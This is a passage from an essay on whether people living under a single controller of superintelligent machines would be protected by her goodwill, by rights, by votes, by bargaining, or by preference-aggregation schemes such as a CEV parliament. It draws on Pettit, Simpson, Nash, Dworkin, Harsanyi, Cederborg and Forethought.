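Thinking can also make people more consistent by leading them to give less. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic told some participants that people tend to give more to one identified victim than to victims described by statistics. Donations to an identified girl fell by about half, from roughly $2.80 to $1.40, while donations to statistical victims stayed at around $1.20. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), they found no preference for identified victims, so the original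 study is weak evidence that people respond to such arguments by giving less.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read one philosophical article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

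An hour or two of argument changed what some students bought for lunch, which is encouraging, but the change was small and the setting favoured it. Teachers chose the topic and the reading, and the students had classmates to argue with. A controller reflecting alone would choose the topic and the reading herself, and decide whether to argue with anyone. We also can't tell from the study how much of the change came from the reasoning rather than from the video or from learning what classmates thought. And the students changed their behaviour over weeks, whereas the optimists' forecast covers centuries in which a person might also redesign her own mind, and no experiment can test a forecast like that.

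Professional ethicists have thought about morality for decades. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed nearly 600 professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). About 60 per cent of the ethicists thought it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other departments. But the ethicists didn't clearly eat less of it, and they didn't behave unambiguously better than both other groups on any of the eight moral issues in the study.

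Some ethicists may have held stricter views before they studied ethics, so even the difference in opinion may not come from reflection. If it does, the results are a little more encouraging for people under a controller than they look. An ethicist who thinks eating beef is wrong still has to give up beef, while a controller with enough machines could act on a new conviction without giving up anything she would notice. But she would still have to reach that conviction, and four in ten ethicists did not think eating beef was wrong.

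## Goodwill compared with rights, votes and bargaining power

Suppose the woman with the farms thinks for a century and ends up kind. She feeds ten billion people, lets the villagers stay on their coast, and asks them before she helps. Philip Pettit would still object to her position, because these people live as they do only with her permission, which she could withdraw at any time.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces to the Romans the idea that a slave is unfree however much latitude the master allows. One agent *dominates* another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. An agent interferes by removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. The worker has latitude but not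 liberty, because she can speak only as long as the employer is willing.

Pettit requires only that people have enough security in the choices that matter for a good life, such as where to live and whom to associate with, to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The villagers lack that security. They would be unwise to insult the woman, however kind she is. She would dominate them even if she had bought the coast in secret and they had never heard of her.

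American colonists similarly complained that Britain could take their last penny if it chose to. Britain might never have done so, but, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still".

Niko Kolodny, whose view Pettit discusses in the same paper, thinks the worse evil is subordination, or ranking below another person. As Pettit reads him, a stronger party may be able to end subordination by refusing to use or endorse her power. The woman could move into a small house, forbid anyone to bow to her, and say she wishes she didn't own the farms. She might then no longer be anyone's superior in Kolodny's sense, but everybody would still need her permission to eat.

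Her kindness still has value. A man facing starvation would sensibly choose a kind master over freedom. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go may also wonder what is wrong with a power she will never use. But her subjects have good reason to want more than her kindness, because they can't know that she won't use that power and they have nowhere else to go.

### Whether rights depend on goodwill too

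A right protects someone only if judges, police officers or neighbours are willing to enforce it. If they all lose interest, the person who holds the right is no safer than a slave whose master is no longer kind. Rights may therefore seem to replace one person's goodwill with other people's.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, develops this reply. Pettit thinks people are free only if something outside a powerful person's own will holds that person back. For example, a man who drinks too much might give a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and ask the friend to return it only on a day's notice. The friend interferes with the man's drinking but doesn't dominate him, because the man set the terms. If the friend made him wait only because the friend thought it would be good for him, that would be domination, however kind the motive.

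Simpson then imagines three masters and a slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave clearly depends on those two. If all three are kind, two of them would have to turn against him before he was in danger, but he still has reason to stay on good terms with them.

Simpson compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of a caste once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well. The man is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not several. His neighbours now all reject the caste system, so he draws water without thinking about danger. But only their convictions stop them from attacking him together. Everyone lives among people who could combine against them, so Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense.

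Pettit could answer that only a single agent can dominate someone. To test whether one master does, we imagine that he wants to interfere while everyone else's wishes stay the same. None of the three kind masters could then interfere with the slave, so none would dominate the slave. Simpson thinks Pettit can't consistently say this, because Pettit relies on citizens to control their government through their readiness to resist it together. If citizens have power over the government before they join forces, they also have power over each of their neighbours. Simpson's own view is that freedom requires civic virtue.

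He seems right that people always depend to some extent on others' attitudes. But the risk depends heavily on how many people would have to change their minds. Suppose a man's safety depends on one kind master, who has a 10 per cent chance of turning against him in a given decade. Now suppose it depends instead on nine judges, each with the same chance of turning, and he is in danger only if at least five do. If the judges change their minds independently, the risk falls to about 1 in 1,100. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a panic that turns all nine at once, the risk rises to about 5 per cent. Rights are therefore much safer than one person's goodwill when the people who enforce them think independently, but only somewhat safer when a single panic could turn them all.

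A charter of rights that the woman proclaims herself would add very little. If her own machines enforce it and obey her, she is in effect all nine judges, and the risk is 10 per cent again. Votes have the same weakness. Even if she held honest elections and carried out the results, voters would have influence only as long as she allowed it. In Pettit's theory, citizens can back up their votes with protest, civil disobedience and, as a last resort, revolution, but none of these would force the woman to do anything.

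Rights could be much stronger if the woman were unable to change the machines' instructions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. People's rights would then no longer depend on anyone's continuing willingness to enforce them. Somebody would still have to be willing to set up the system, but people would need the woman's generosity only once, rather than every day as they do when they rely on her goodwill alone.

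### Dividing one unit

People who have something to withhold can bargain instead of relying on kindness. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational parties would divide what they can produce together. Each has a *fallback*, what they would get without a deal. Nash showed that only one division meets a few plausible conditions, the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

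Suppose the woman and a labourer can bring in a harvest worth 1, and each values every extra bit of it as much as the last. Without a deal, she would get 0.9 and he would get nothing. The deal therefore adds 0.1, and each takes half of it, so she ends up with 0.95 and he ends up with 0.05. In general, if her fallback is d and his is e, he gets

e + (1 − d − e)/2

| Her fallback | His fallback | She gets | He gets |
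|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If better machines raise her fallback from 0.5 to 1, the labourer's share falls from a quarter to nothing, even if he works as hard as before and the harvest is the same size. If his own fallback is −0.1, she can make him worse off than if he had never met her, for example by burning down his hut. If she can credibly threaten to do this without losing anything herself, he works for nothing and she doesn't have to carry out the threat.

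Bargaining does not protect the labourer at all when she can do without him, which is when he most needs protection. Goodwill might still help him, but if her utility is linear, as in this example, she would give him something only if she cared about him more than about herself. With the diminishing returns of the allocation model, she could care about him much less and still share. To give him 0.05 of the harvest out of kindness alone, she would have to put at least 1/19 as much weight on his utility as on her own if γ is 1, and at least 1/361 as much if γ is 2.

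Very rich people give some of their money away voluntarily. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion and their giving at about $50 billion a year, which is around 6 per cent of their income if their wealth earns 5 per cent a year. That share is close to what the labourer gets when her fallback is 0.9, but much of the money goes to universities, museums and other causes that do little for people in his position.

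Goodwill can also give people some bargaining power. A hunger striker threatens to harm only himself, so his threat works only on someone who cares whether he lives or who needs the support of people who care. Even then, the threat is weak. In 1981, ten prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death, and the British government still refused to recognise them as political prisoners.

David Gauthier's contractarian theory derives morality from mutual advantage and relies on bargains of this kind. The parties divide the gains so that the largest concession anyone makes, as a proportion of what they could have claimed, is as small as possible. In the harvest example, this gives the same division as Nash's solution.

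Gauthier also says nobody may start bargaining from a position they gained by making others worse off. This would rule out the threat to burn the hut, and it might require the woman to give up any land she had seized by force. But Gauthier thinks people have reason to accept this restriction only because they expect to benefit from cooperating. The woman expects no benefit from cooperating with the labourer, so the theory gives her no reason to treat him fairly. Like Hume's powerless creatures, he can rely only on the kindness of someone stronger.

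### Counting hostile preferences

A rule could instead give everyone's preferences equal weight, whatever they have to offer. The labourer's preferences would then count as much as the woman's, but so would those of everyone who hates him. Counting hostile preferences like these endangers the universally disliked man in the allocation model.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what one gets oneself, from *external preferences*, about what other people get. In one of his examples, racists who are not themselves sick want a scarce medicine to go to a white man instead of a black man who needs it more. If the government counts their wishes, the black man may lose the medicine because other people think less of him.

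Dworkin objected to counting external preferences even when they are kind. Suppose 50 people in a town want a theatre and 40 want a swimming pool. Another 20 would use neither, but admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. If the town counts everyone, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin calls this double counting, because a swimmer benefits both from his own preference and from someone else's preference that he get what he wants.

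Dworkin didn't think a democracy could filter out external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, since a vote doesn't show the voter's reasons. External preferences are also often entangled with personal ones, as when a white student would be more comfortable with white classmates because he looks down on black people. Dworkin therefore defended rights as a way of taking some decisions away from the majority when prejudice is likely to determine the result.

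The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He would ignore only clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill towards them, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice.

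The online post *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers similar choices for adding up the preferences of all humanity. If we ignored every preference about other people, we would also discard most preferences about society, including the wish that others be free from oppression. If we ignored only the hostile ones, we could still count a preference for punishment that deters crime or gives a victim retribution, but not for punishment as abstract justice. A ruler's wish that unbelievers suffer because he thinks they deserve it would therefore not count. But the post notes that hostility is hard to define, since wanting to rank above others is very similar to wanting them to rank below.

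Excluding all external preferences would be disastrous for people under a single controller, though Dworkin was writing about governments. The woman's concern for others consists entirely of external preferences, so a machine that acted only on what she wanted for herself would leave them nothing. Harsanyi's narrower exclusion would serve them much better because it would remove her grudges but keep her kindness, though it would not help anyone she has no feelings about.

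### A parliament that rewards hatred

A machine that carried out Yudkowsky's CEV would need a way to handle conflicts between people's extrapolated preferences. Arbital describes one based on a parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed for weighing moral theories against each other. Each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide the result, so that a proposal with 1 per cent of the votes would have a 1 per cent chance of winning. No lottery takes place, but because the delegates expect one, a narrow majority has to offer something for the minority's votes and can't do whatever it likes to everyone else.

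People with influence can use it to protect the weak. By Arbital's reasoning, people who use their influence to protect animals should win, because few others would have a strong wish to hurt animals once they had superintelligent machines.

The same feature can also give enormous influence to people who hate. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny number of fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and should suffer as much as possible. They are not bluffing to get a better deal, because they sincerely believe heretics deserve it. Suppose they are 1 per cent of humanity, and people value the possible futures like this:

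| | Value to a heretic | Value to a fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| A good future for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| A lesser punishment for heretics | −1,000 | 10 |
| The maximum punishment for heretics | −1,000,000 | 100 |

If the delegates can't agree, the heretics' delegates expect a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of the good future and a 1 per cent chance of the maximum punishment. The lottery's average value to a heretic is about −9,999, so they prefer a deal that guarantees the lesser punishment. The fanatics' delegates expect 1 from the lottery and 10 from the deal, so they accept the deal too. The whole parliament therefore votes to torture 99 per cent of humanity to avoid a lottery that would never have taken place.

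The numbers are invented, but Cederborg's argument doesn't depend on them. It holds however terrible the lesser punishment is, as long as the machine can find a far worse one. One reader pointed out that the problem could also arise among five people choosing between cake and spanking, if one of them is a sadist.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in his 2023 note on the Arbital article. If 1 per cent of people truly want everyone else in hell, then at his ratio of a hundred units of harm to one of good, the lottery's expected value for the other 99 per cent is slightly below zero. They would therefore let the 1 per cent have all of the future's resources in exchange for being spared. He agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the starting point for negotiations.

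Cederborg proposes a different repair, in which the machine would count a preference about another person only if it amounted to concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of counting it. The machine would ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, so the heretics would no longer have to make concessions to avoid punishment. Cederborg thinks that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to the individuals in that group unless each has this kind of influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, because billions of other people would otherwise decide. He considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for safety.

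The rule protects well against open hatred but much less against paternalism. People who want to move the villagers into warm houses near a hospital are concerned for their well-being, so the machine would count that preference without the villagers' approval. It might even count an inquisitor's sincere wish to burn heretics to save their souls. If Steve had to approve every preference about him, he would be safe from both, but a small child could then veto his own vaccination. The rule also misses people who want something harmful without thinking about the victims. Someone who wants the coast empty and wild may have no preference about the villagers at all.

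### Trade between people who want different things

Trade can protect minorities without anyone judging which preferences are hostile. Forethought mainly asks whether trade would lead to a nearly ideal future according to the correct moral view, but much of its reasoning also applies to protecting minorities. A collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait might get most of them with a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar civilisation and a few want the universe to contain as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get almost everything they want.

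The villagers could do very well from this kind of trade. Suppose they own a millionth of the reachable galaxies, which they have no use for, and a woman who loves galaxies owns their coast. She would happily trade the coast for their galaxies. People who want little can be secure with a very small share of the world, provided they own that share and someone else wants it.

Trade can help even those who own nothing, if people who care about them have something to offer. In Forethought's example, most people care little about digital minds but could treat them better with little sacrifice. A minority who do care could pay the majority to treat them better. Goodwill can then help even when only a few people feel it, because they can use their bargaining power on behalf of those who have none.

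Forethought expects smaller gains from trade when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with temples to their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer people who mostly care about nature. The prospects for trade are also poor when each group always wants more resources and has a very specific use for them. Such groups might still agree on a mixture. For instance, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

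Kindness can also make trade dangerous. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. If two controllers shared the world and only one cared about the villagers, the other would have a reason to take the villagers hostage. Forethought worries that, on many moral views, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. It also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats.

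Majority rule creates a different danger, because voters may ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to rich countries' drug laws, which ban MDMA and psychedelics even though a hedonist might think they are the best things money can buy. The villagers could own their coast and still lose their way of life if the majority outlawed raising children without modern medicine. Votes would protect that way of life only if there were some rights the majority could not override, but under those rights some of the children would die young.

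All of this assumes that the villagers, or people who care about them, have something to trade. Forethought lists concentration of power among the main obstacles to a good outcome through trade, and notes that any bargain depends on who has power and what would happen without an agreement. When one woman owns everything and needs nobody, she gets 1 without an agreement, and the villagers have nothing she would accept in exchange for the coast.

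The result also depends on when people bargain. Forethought points out that some people might now be content with a limited amount of the goods they want, but may want ever more once they are very rich, making them much harder to satisfy. People who expect to lose their power have another reason to bargain early. Ordinary people can demand property and enforceable rights in return for their cooperation while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers and taxpayers, but not once machines have replaced them.
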